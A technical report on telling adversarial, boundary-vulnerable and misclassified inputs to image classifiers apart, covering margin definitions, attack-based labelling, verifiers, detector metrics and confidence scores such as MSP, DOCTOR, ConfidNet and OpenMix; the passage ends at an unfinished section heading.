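# Detecting adversarial, vulnerable and misclassified inputs to a classifier

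## What adversarial, vulnerable and misclassified inputs are

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. A network can fail on an input in three ways. Its answer may be wrong, or it may be right but so close to a tie that an imperceptible change to the input would reverse it, or an attacker may already have made that change. Researchers build detectors for each of these situations, usually on the same datasets and often with the same scores, so a reader can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

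### From an image to a decision

Most of the research concerns images. Given an image x, a network with K classes computes K numbers, the logits, and predicts the class ŷ(x) with the largest logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. The outputs keep the order of the logits and resemble probabilities, since they are positive and add up to 1. The largest output, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is a natural measure of confidence, although Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *RAT* that a network may also give a high probability to a wrong answer.

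The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit. When an image crosses it, its predicted class changes. A norm measures the size of the change needed to move an image across the boundary. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x.

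A change that is small in the ℓ∞ norm can be large in the ℓ2 norm. CIFAR-10, the standard test bed, consists of colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each image is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each value change by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Changing every value by the full budget gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, allows only 0.5 on its ℓ2 track.

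An attack searches the ε-ball for a point where the classifier fails. Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how each pixel value affects the network's loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse). They shift the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pull it back if it has left the ball, and repeat. The usual benchmark is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: two versions of a projected-gradient attack with different losses, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for a nearby boundary point, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. An attack that changes the prediction proves that the input was vulnerable, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it wasn't, since a better search might have succeeded.

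At each step of adversarial training, an attack alters the training images within the ball to raise the loss, and training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Networks trained this way keep their decisions under small changes to the input far more often than ordinary networks, though not always.

### The three definitions

Let y be the true class of x, and fix a norm and a budget ε.

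- A misclassified input is one with ŷ(x) ≠ y, whatever the cause.
- A vulnerable input is an unaltered x for which some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x).
- An adversarial example is an x′ that somebody made from a clean input x of true class y, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, such that ŷ(x′) ≠ y.

Vulnerability has a shorter statement in terms of distance. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define the input margin as the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction:

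d_in(x) = inf{‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x)}

An input is vulnerable when d_in(x) ≤ ε and robust otherwise. Computing the margin d_in(x) exactly is intractable for deep networks in general. An attack that crosses the boundary gives an upper bound on the margin, because a nearer crossing may exist.

The logit margin, d_out(x), is the gap between the two largest logits. It takes much less computation, since it needs only a single pass through the network. The last layer of a typical network is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, so the logit margin also has a geometric meaning in that feature space. There, the distance from an image to the boundary between classes i and j equals the difference of their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance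 to the nearest boundary. Whether images far from the boundary in feature space are also far from it in pixel space is an empirical question, which Ngnawé and colleagues study under the name of margin consistency.

The three definitions depend on different facts. Identifying a misclassified input requires knowing its true class. Identifying a vulnerable input requires no label, because vulnerability depends on the model, the norm and ε. The same image can be vulnerable at ε = 8/255 and robust at ε = 2/255. Whether an input is adversarial depends on how it was made. The same pixels would be an adversarial example if an attacker had produced them from another image, but an ordinary error if they had come straight from a camera. An altered image that the network still classifies correctly is only a failed attempt at an adversarial example.

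Out-of-distribution inputs, a separate concept, come from a source unlike the training data, as when a CIFAR-10 network receives photographs of house numbers. They may or may not have been tampered with, and they can lie at any distance from the decision boundary.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number x, the classes are "plus" and "minus", and their logits are 5x and −5x respectively. The boundary is then at 0, the input margin is |x| and the logit margin is 10|x|. In the examples below, ε is 0.1 and the true class is always plus.

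| Input | x | Prediction | Input margin | MSP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | plus | 0.50 | 0.993 | correct and robust |
| B | 0.04 | plus | 0.04 | 0.599 | correct and vulnerable |
| C | −0.03 | minus | 0.03 | 0.574 | wrong and vulnerable |
| D | −0.40 | minus | 0.40 | 0.982 | wrong but robust |
| E | −0.03 | minus | 0.03 | 0.574 | adversarial example, made by moving B by −0.07 |

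The classifier misclassifies input D with 98% confidence, and no change within the budget will alter its answer, so stability under small changes is not evidence of correctness. It also misclassifies input C, but a shift of slightly more than 0.03 would correct the answer. Vulnerability can therefore help when an input is misclassified, although with more than two classes the change might only replace one wrong answer with another.

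C and E are the same number, but one is a clean input and the other was made by an attacker, so no function of x alone can separate them. A clean image and an adversarial one, each with 3,072 values, are very unlikely to match exactly, so a detector may be able to identify some adversarial examples, provided that attacks leave a statistical trace.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the inputs whose score passes a threshold. Positives are inputs of the kind the detector is meant to catch, and negatives are all other inputs. The true positive rate is the share of positives it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives it flags. Loosening the threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either.

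Papers often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives, and it is useful when missing a positive would be harmful.

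The five inputs above show how much AUROC and FPR@95 depend on which inputs the detector is meant to find, even when the score stays the same. If low MSP is treated as suspicious, the clean inputs rank C, B, D, A from most to least suspicious. When the target is vulnerable inputs, the positives are B and C, which rank highest, so AUROC is 1 and FPR@95 is 0. When the target is misclassified inputs, the positives are C and D. One of the four positive-negative pairs (D and B) is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 0.75. A threshold loose enough to catch D also flags B, one of the two negatives, so FPR@95 is 50%. When E is added and the target is adversarial examples, E ranks above A, B and D but ties with C, so AUROC is 0.875 and FPR@95 is 25%.

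### Competing definitions in the literature

Papers define adversarial inputs differently. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions in the literature, each of which compares the prediction on the altered input, ŷ(x′), with something different. The "prediction change" definition compares it with the prediction on the original input, ŷ(x), the "corrupted instance" definition with the true class of the original input, and the "error region" definition with the true class of the altered input. The three definitions coincide if the original prediction was right and the change is too small to affect the true class, but neither condition holds in general.

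The definition of a vulnerable input above follows prediction change, and that of an adversarial example follows corrupted instance. The two differ on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) notes that under prediction change, the original answer may be wrong and the new one may be right or wrong. An attacker who moved C to +0.03 would therefore have succeeded, even though the change corrected an error. Under corrupted instance, D counts as a failure before anyone changes it.

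Diochnos and colleagues favour the error-region definition, and one of their test cases shows why. Inputs are strings of random bits, and the correct label and the prediction are each "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the correct label depends on two bits, and the classifier requires those two and eighteen others to be 1. By their formula, an attacker must flip about ten bits on average to change the prediction, so the classifier looks robust. Yet an attacker needs at most three flips to cause an error, because setting the two bits that matter to 1 makes the correct label "yes" while the prediction nearly always stays "no". If the classifier instead matches the correct label on every input, no number of flips causes an error, though enough flips still change the prediction.

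The error-region definition usually can't be applied to images because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, nobody has labelled the altered inputs. Experimenters therefore assume that a small change doesn't affect the true class. This seems reasonable at a budget of 8/255, where a person barely sees the difference, but it would need checking for larger budgets.

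Designers of detectors face the same choice. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which concerns attacks confined to a patch of the image, describes some designers who want a detector to catch every altered input that the classifier gets wrong, and others who want it to catch only alterations that change the prediction. The second kind of detector can miss an attack that starts from a misclassified input like D and leaves the wrong prediction unchanged.

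Papers also differ in what they mean by "robust" and "non-robust". Ngnawé and colleagues call vulnerable inputs non-robust, whether or not they are classified correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) counts an input as robustly classified only if every point in its ε-ball, including the input itself, is assigned the true class. D is robust in the first sense but not in the second. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) calls the most susceptible samples "attackable" and the least susceptible "robust", so a sample can be neither. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the same terms to text.

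"Non-robust features" are patterns in the data that a model relies on for its predictions and that an attacker can manipulate without changing what a person sees in the input. "Non-robust" here describes a pattern, not an individual image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which do not.

### Counting on a real classifier

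For clean inputs, published accuracy figures partly show how common the three kinds are in practice. PA20, as Ngnawé and colleagues label an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, has an accuracy of 88.61% and a robust accuracy of 61.04% at ε = 8/255. Croce and colleagues list the same figures on their leaderboard. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly everywhere in their ε-ball. Subtraction converts the two percentages into counts for the 10,000 test images, and the same arithmetic works for two other entries on the leaderboard.

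| CIFAR-10 network | Correct, no attack succeeded | Correct but vulnerable | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | 0 | 9,478 | 522 |
| PA20, WideResNet-28-10 | 6,104 | 2,757 | 1,139 |
| Top entry, WideResNet-94-16 | 7,371 | 1,997 | 632 |

The first two networks share an architecture. PA20 has far fewer vulnerable decisions than the ordinary network but more than twice as many errors. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy across many robust models, each compared with an ordinary model of the same architecture. The much larger network in the last row recovers most of the lost accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Every correct decision by the ordinary network is vulnerable at this budget, so a vulnerability detector would be of little use there. It becomes useful only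 once training has made some decisions robust.

The figure of 2,757 is a lower bound because an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy. A stronger search may succeed on some of the 6,104 images that withstood AutoAttack.

We also can't tell from the two percentages how many of PA20's 1,139 misclassified images are vulnerable, because the evaluation attacks only images that the network classifies correctly. In a demonstration in their documentation, Croce and colleagues run part of AutoAttack on 50 images, of which the network classifies 46 correctly. The first attack starts from those 46 and succeeds on 19. The second takes the remaining 27 and succeeds on one, which leaves 26 of 50, a robust accuracy of 52%. The four misclassified images are never attacked, since they have already failed at distance zero. In the same way, PA20's 1,139 errors count against its robust accuracy whether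 they resemble C or D. Depending on how many of them are vulnerable, the total number of vulnerable images is between 2,757 and 3,896, not counting those that AutoAttack missed.

Some evidence suggests that many of the errors lie close to the boundary. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Yan and Weng estimated a median ℓ∞ input margin of about 0.0005 for misclassified images and 0.0033 for correct ones. But these medians don't show exactly how many errors lie close to the boundary, and they trained the network against a budget of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the 8/255 that applies to PA20.

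A proper count requires an estimate of the margin for every image, including the misclassified ones. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the margins by running FAB, with no limit on distance, on the whole test set. To check the estimates, they took the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255, and compared it with the robust accuracy from AutoAttack. Across their CIFAR-10 models, the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on average.

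## Labelling test inputs and measuring a detector

Measuring a detector requires test inputs already labelled as positive or negative. The labelling method is different for adversarial, vulnerable and misclassified inputs, and labelling mistakes change the detector's score.

### Misclassified inputs

To find misclassified inputs, the experimenter runs the classifier on a labelled test set and marks every input whose prediction differs from its label. Some labels are wrong, so when the classifier predicts the right class for a mislabelled input, this method counts the prediction as an error.

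A few wrong labels can greatly change a detector's measured performance when the classifier is accurate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier makes 522 apparent errors on 10,000 images. Suppose that 52 of these are labelling mistakes, and that a detector ranks all 470 real errors above every correct decision. The 52 mislabelled images look like any other correct decisions, so each ranks above a random negative about half the time, and AUROC is 0.95 instead of 1. FPR@95 changes much more. To catch 95% of the 522 positives, the detector must flag 26 of the 52 mislabelled images, and a threshold loose enough to do that also flags about half of the correct decisions, so FPR@95 is about 50%. Checking the 522 apparent errors by hand would remove most of the problem.

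### Vulnerable inputs

Labelling vulnerable inputs requires an estimate of the input margin. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which search for the worst error within a given ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes an error. AutoAttack is normally run at a fixed budget, so it shows only whether it found an error within one ε. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, so it returns a distance that the experimenter can compare with any ε.

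Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe how FAB finds that distance. At the current point x, the attack replaces the network with a linear approximation. The distance from x to the approximate boundary between the original class c and another class l is then

|f_l(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖_q

Here f_l and f_c are the logits, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and q denotes the dual norm, which is ℓ1 when ℓ∞ measures the change. FAB picks the class with the nearest boundary and moves to a point on or just past that boundary, with a bias towards the original image. Whenever the prediction changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues. It keeps the point closest to the original at which the prediction changed.

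An input's label can depend on the choice of attack. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% at ε = 8/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard fixed-budget attack, left 90.2% of the images correctly classified when it used the usual cross-entropy loss. The logits were so large that the gradient of this loss rounded to zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. Dividing all logits by a million changes no prediction, but it reduced the figure to 12.9%, and a larger step size then brought it down to 2.5%. FAB, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits, left only 0.3% correctly classified. An experimenter who relied on the first run would have labelled about 90% of the images as robust when nearly all were vulnerable.

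FAB can also miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein compared attacks under the ℓ∞ norm in 30 combinations of model and budget, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. FAB with 100 random restarts gave the lowest robust accuracy in 17 of them, but in its worst case it gave a robust accuracy 17.1 percentage points higher than the best attack did.

AutoAttack reduces the risk by combining four attacks and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) applied it to more than 50 published classifiers. For all but two, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten points. Croce and Hein still recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically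 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard lists a best known accuracy for each model beside AutoAttack's figure.

Cinà and colleagues go further and record the smallest distance that any of 102 attack implementations finds for each input. They report that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results, and that many return the last altered image they tried instead of the best one. Raina and Gales, however, found that different attacks rank samples by margin in nearly the same order, so changing the attack mostly means adjusting the threshold. Adjusting the threshold would not help with the PGD run above, because the attack failed outright on most images.

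Ngnawé and colleagues' FAB estimates of robust accuracy differed from AutoAttack's by 1.3 percentage points on average on CIFAR-10 and by 0.48 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These gaps are small for a whole test set, but a gap of 1.3 points means the two methods give different results on at least 130 of 10,000 images, and possibly more, since differences in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. FAB is also part of AutoAttack, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

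Attack software usually counts a misclassified image as successfully attacked before changing it. If the experimenter gives the attack the true class, every misclassified image will therefore be labelled vulnerable, even one as stable as input D in the earlier example. To label these images correctly, the experimenter must give the attack the predicted class instead.

### Undecided inputs

Proving that an input is robust requires a verifier, a program that tries to show that no change within a given distance alters the prediction. Let U be the size of the smallest change found to alter the prediction, and L the largest distance that a verifier has proved safe. The input is vulnerable if U ≤ ε, robust if L ≥ ε, and undecided if L < ε < U.

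*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a binary search that narrows the gap. It starts with bounds of 0 and 16/255 and runs the verifier at the midpoint. A proof of robustness raises the lower bound to the midpoint, and a counterexample lowers the upper bound to it. Suppose the verifier proves robustness at 8/255, finds a counterexample at 12/255, and then runs out of time at 10/255. The image is robust at 8/255, vulnerable at 12/255 and undecided at 10/255.

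On small networks, there may be no undecided inputs. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) tested one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on all the others.

A time limit on the verifier brings back the band of undecided inputs. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), the verifier had 120 seconds per image, and the images on which it ran out of time account for the whole gap between the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. The band may also widen as the perturbation budget grows. *FocusBranch* (2026), which concerns attacks that change a few whole pixels, reports that its verifier succeeded on 99.8% of cases with three altered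 pixels but 86.6% with five. Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit of exact verification at about 100,000 activations, which rules it out for large networks such as PA20, the adversarially trained network discussed earlier. In tests on such networks, "robust" therefore usually means that no attack succeeded.

Some experimenters drop the undecided inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) excludes cases that time out from its robustness statistics. These are about 1% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 5% on TaxiNet, a set of runway images. Dropping undecided inputs from a detector test could make the result look better than it is, because inputs with margins near ε are probably hard for both the verifier and the detector. It is safer to report how many inputs are undecided and compute the result twice, counting them first as vulnerable and then as robust.

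Even when a verifier returns a definite answer, the resulting label can be wrong close to the decision boundary. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) set ε to 0.999 times the exact margin, so that no counterexample existed, but several verifiers still reported one.

Raina and Gales deliberately leave a gap between attackable and robust samples because people differ in which changes they notice. They set the two thresholds at 0.05 and 0.39, about 13 and 99 of the 255 brightness steps.

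### Adversarial examples

Experimenters have to make the adversarial positives themselves, so a result means little unless they state the attack, the norm and ε. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) tested eight detectors on four datasets. One detector, MagNet, trains a network to reconstruct clean images and flags any image the network reconstructs badly. Against FGSM, an ℓ∞ attack that takes a single gradient step, MagNet caught 0.72% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, 3.11% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255.

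The result also depends on whether failed attacks count as positives. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Aldahdooh and colleagues used classified 89.11% of clean images correctly. It classified 46.51% correctly after a high-confidence version of the Carlini–Wagner attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 0.78% after PGD with the same budget. If every altered image counts as a positive, the classifier still gets nearly half of the Carlini–Wagner positives right. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks, which suits an operator who wants to prevent wrong decisions, but one who wants to know whether somebody is attacking the system should count failed attacks too.

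Images that the classifier already got wrong raise a similar problem. The classifier was wrong on 10.89% of images before the Carlini–Wagner attack and 53.49% after it. Unless the attack corrected some of the original errors, about a fifth of its apparent successes were images the classifier already got wrong. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer returns such an image unchanged, so the same pixels can appear among both the positives and the negatives. Experimenters can avoid this by attacking only correctly classified images. They should still keep the misclassified clean images among the negatives, since a deployed detector will receive such images and a detector based on low confidence may well flag them.

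Images with harmless noise also belong among the negatives. Suppose a detector responds equally to any alteration, whether an attacker or a poor camera caused it. If all the negatives are untouched images, its AUROC is 1. If half of them carry random noise, it gives those the same score as the adversarial images, and its AUROC falls to 0.75. Aldahdooh and colleagues added noisy images for two of their eight detectors and treated them as clean, with noise the same size as the adversarial change. They also trained and tested those two on one attack at a time, so the scores don't measure how well either detector would handle an unfamiliar attack. Unlike adaptive attackers, the attackers in their study did not know about the detectors.

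### Choosing a measure

A detection rate means little without its false positive rate. In the same comparison, feature squeezing, which checks whether the prediction changes when the image is simplified, caught 29.33% of the FGSM images at 8/255. DNR, which trains extra classifiers on the network's internal features, caught 32.09%. But DNR also flagged 10.01% of clean images, while feature squeezing flagged 5.07%, so these figures don't show which is better. A fair comparison evaluates both detectors at the same false positive rate or uses AUROC, which covers all thresholds. FPR@95 suits an operator who has to catch nearly everything.

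Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises both across all thresholds. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common positives are. A random detector's AUPR is about the share of inputs that are positive, so readers need that share to interpret an AUPR. Ngnawé and colleagues give 0.5 as the AUPR of a random detector, which holds only when half the inputs are positive. Raina and Gales instead report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) at a single threshold. They choose the threshold that gives the best F1, which makes the detector look better than it is if the choice is made on the test data.

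A detector of misclassified inputs is usually meant to let the classifier abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The four clean inputs from the earlier example, accepted in order of MSP, show the calculation.

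| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| A, D | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| A, D, B | 75% | 1 | 0.33 |
| A, D, B, C | 100% | 2 | 0.50 |

The average of the four risks is 0.33. A perfect score would rank both correct inputs first, giving risks of 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.50 and an AURC of 0.21. AURC can't reach zero here because the classifier is wrong on half of the inputs.

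AURC therefore rewards an accurate classifier as well as a good detector. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of inputs, with a score that ranks every error last, has an AURC of about 0.005, as does a classifier that is wrong on 0.5% of inputs and has a random score. AURC is suited to choosing between complete systems, whereas AUROC is better for comparing how well different scores find the errors of a given classifier.

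### Base rates

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of the adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its flags are right. On a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and clean inputs, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right, but its AUROC would be the same in both settings.

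Vulnerable inputs are far more common, making up 28% to 39% of the test set for PA20 by the earlier count. If a third of the million inputs were vulnerable, a detector with the same two error rates would raise about 317,000 correct flags and 6,700 false ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. Misclassified inputs fall in between. At the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's error rate of 5.22%, 84% of the flags would be right.

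If only 100 inputs in a million are adversarial, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for even half of the flags to be right. The CIFAR-10 test set, with 10,000 clean images, is too small to confirm such a rate. A detector with that rate would wrongly flag one of the images on average, and a detector that flagged none could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

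## Detecting misclassified inputs

A detector of misclassified inputs has to estimate, without access to the true class, how likely the classifier's decision is to be wrong. The usual baseline flags an input when its maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls below a threshold.

### Why maximum softmax probability works

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

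| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | AUROC of MSP | Mean MSP on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| IMDb film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |

The errors have high confidence on average, but the correct decisions usually have higher confidence, so MSP can separate them. The last column alone doesn't prove that softmax probabilities are misleading, though Hendrycks and Gimpel take it as a sign that they are. If a classifier had 100% confidence on three quarters of its inputs and 80% on the rest, and exactly those success rates, it would have an error rate of 5% and a mean MSP of 80% on its errors. Their test with random noise is better evidence, because their MNIST network classified the noise as a digit with an average confidence of 91%.

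*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) derives the best possible detector, which explains why MSP is hard to beat. This detector flags an input x when Pe(x), the probability that the prediction on x is wrong, exceeds a threshold. Pe(x) is one minus the true probability of the predicted class. Nobody knows that probability for a real image, but MSP is the network's estimate of it.

The estimate can be too high and still be useful, because a detector uses it only to rank inputs. Suppose the predictions on three inputs have a 95%, 80% and 60% chance of being right, and their MSPs are 0.999, 0.98 and 0.90. The network is overconfident on all three, but the MSPs rank them correctly. Overconfidence harms detection when it is uneven enough to change the ranking. If the third input had an MSP of 0.995, any threshold that flagged it would also flag the second, whose prediction is more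 likely to be right.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *OpenMix* that ordinary training encourages such errors. The cross-entropy loss pushes the probability of the labelled class towards 1 on every training image, however ambiguous. Training also includes few examples from the regions between classes, where the network should be uncertain.

### Other scores from the same outputs

The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits. Entropy, −Σ p log p, uses all the class probabilities and is highest when they are equal. DOCTOR uses the sum of the squared probabilities, g(x) = Σ p². With two classes, all of these scores rank inputs the same way as MSP, because each depends only on the larger probability. With three classes they can disagree, as in this example.

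| | Output P | Output Q |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 | 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 |
| MSP | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Logit margin | 0.41 | 1.18 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sum of squares | 0.52 | 0.46 |

MSP and the logit margin rank Q as the safer prediction, while entropy and DOCTOR rank P as safer. If the probabilities are accurate, P is wrong 40% of the time and Q 38%, so MSP ranks them correctly. The other scores can improve on MSP only where the probabilities are inaccurate. In practice the difference is usually small. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a score equivalent to entropy and found that its results closely followed those of MSP.

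DOCTOR flags an input when (1 − g)/g exceeds a threshold. The quantity 1 − g is the chance of an error if the true class and the prediction were both drawn at random from the network's probabilities. Granese and colleagues prove that it is related to the actual chance of error:

(1 − √g) − Δ ≤ Pe ≤ (1 − g) + Δ, where Δ = 2√(2·KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. For output P, the bounds are 0.28 and 0.48 if the probabilities are exact. A divergence of only 0.01 makes Δ about 0.28, which widens the range to between 0 and 0.76. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the network's probabilities are nearly exact.

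Without any change to the input, DOCTOR had an AUROC of 0.940 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.938 for MSP, and the two tied on Tiny ImageNet and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Granese and colleagues report larger gains on text, including 0.844 compared with 0.837 on the IMDb reviews. But those reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, so DOCTOR and MSP should rank them identically. A second version of DOCTOR uses the score (1 − MSP)/MSP, so its AUROC should match MSP's exactly, but the paper reports 0.685 for it on CIFAR-10. These gaps must come from how the experiment computed AUROC, perhaps from its choice of thresholds.

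DOCTOR gains more when it can alter the image before scoring it. It shifts every pixel value by 0.00035 in the direction that raises (1 − g)/g, then scores the shifted image. This raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.952 and reduced FPR@95 from 17.9% to 13.9%. The resulting score depends partly on how quickly confidence falls around the image, which the outputs at a single point don't show.

Scores designed to find out-of-distribution inputs often do worse than MSP at detecting misclassified ones. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature before applying the softmax, and can also perturb the image. At very low temperatures it ranks inputs by the gap between the two largest logits, and at very high ones by how far the largest logit exceeds the average. Temperatures around 1,000 suit out-of-distribution detection, but Granese and colleagues got better results on misclassified inputs with low temperatures,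 and chose 1.3. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, MSP had an AUROC of 0.901, DOCTOR 0.902, the largest logit 0.850 and ODIN 0.795. A weakness of the largest logit as a score is that adding the same number to every logit changes it but leaves the class probabilities the same.

### Learning to recognise errors

A designer can train a second network to predict errors instead of deriving a score from the classifier's outputs. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, train theirs to estimate the probability that the classifier gives the true class. If this probability exceeds 1/2, no other class can have a higher one, so the prediction is right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must be above 1/K, so the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction could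 be right or wrong. MSP has no cutoff below which the prediction must be wrong. For a two-class output of 0.65 and 0.35, MSP is 0.65 whether the prediction is right or wrong, but the true-class probability is 0.65 if it is right and 0.35 if it is wrong.

Since nobody knows the true class at test time, their network, ConfidNet, learns to estimate its probability:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way, then freeze its weights.
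2. Attach five fully connected layers to its late features, ending in a single number between 0 and 1.
3. Train these layers on the labelled training images to minimise the squared difference between that number and the true-class probability.
4. Fine-tune a separate copy of the feature layers for ConfidNet, so that the classifier's own predictions stay the same.

On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet raised AUROC from 0.915 to 0.921 and AUPR, with errors as the positive class, from 0.454 to 0.499. The gain was largest for a small MNIST network, where AUPR rose from 0.377 to 0.574.

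ConfidNet has few errors to learn from. The true-class probability equals MSP on every training image that the classifier gets right, so when the classifier fits its training data almost perfectly, ConfidNet learns little more than to copy MSP. Corbière and colleagues tried training it on a held-out tenth of the data instead, but the small MNIST network was so accurate that this set also contained few errors, and AUPR fell to 0.334. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96% of training images but only 66% of held-out ones, training on the held-out set improved results very slightly.

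OpenMix avoids this shortage by creating uncertain examples. Zhu and colleagues first tried Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it receives an unrelated image. This helps detect out-of-distribution inputs, but it made errors harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of a DenseNet fell from 0.931 to 0.914. The training also lowered the network's confidence on correct predictions, which narrowed the gap in confidence between correct and wrong predictions.

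OpenMix adds an extra "reject" class during training and blends ordinary images with outliers in random proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% outlier has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "reject". At test time, the detector drops the reject class and uses ordinary MSP over the original classes.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, OpenMix raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.931 to 0.948. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct decisions, the share of errors accepted fell from 30% to 22%. Zhu and colleagues call this share FPR95, but they treat correct decisions as the positives, so it differs from the FPR@95 used elsewhere in this report. The full method worked better than either part alone. With a ResNet-110, the AUROC was 0.901 for the ordinary network, 0.912 with only the reject class, 0.871 with only image blending, and 0.921 with both.

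OpenMix also raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2%, which accounts for part of its lower AURC. The method's main drawback is that it needs extra data. The CIFAR experiments used 300,000 outlier images, six times the size of the original training set, although using random noise instead also gave a notable improvement.

### The input margin as a confidence score

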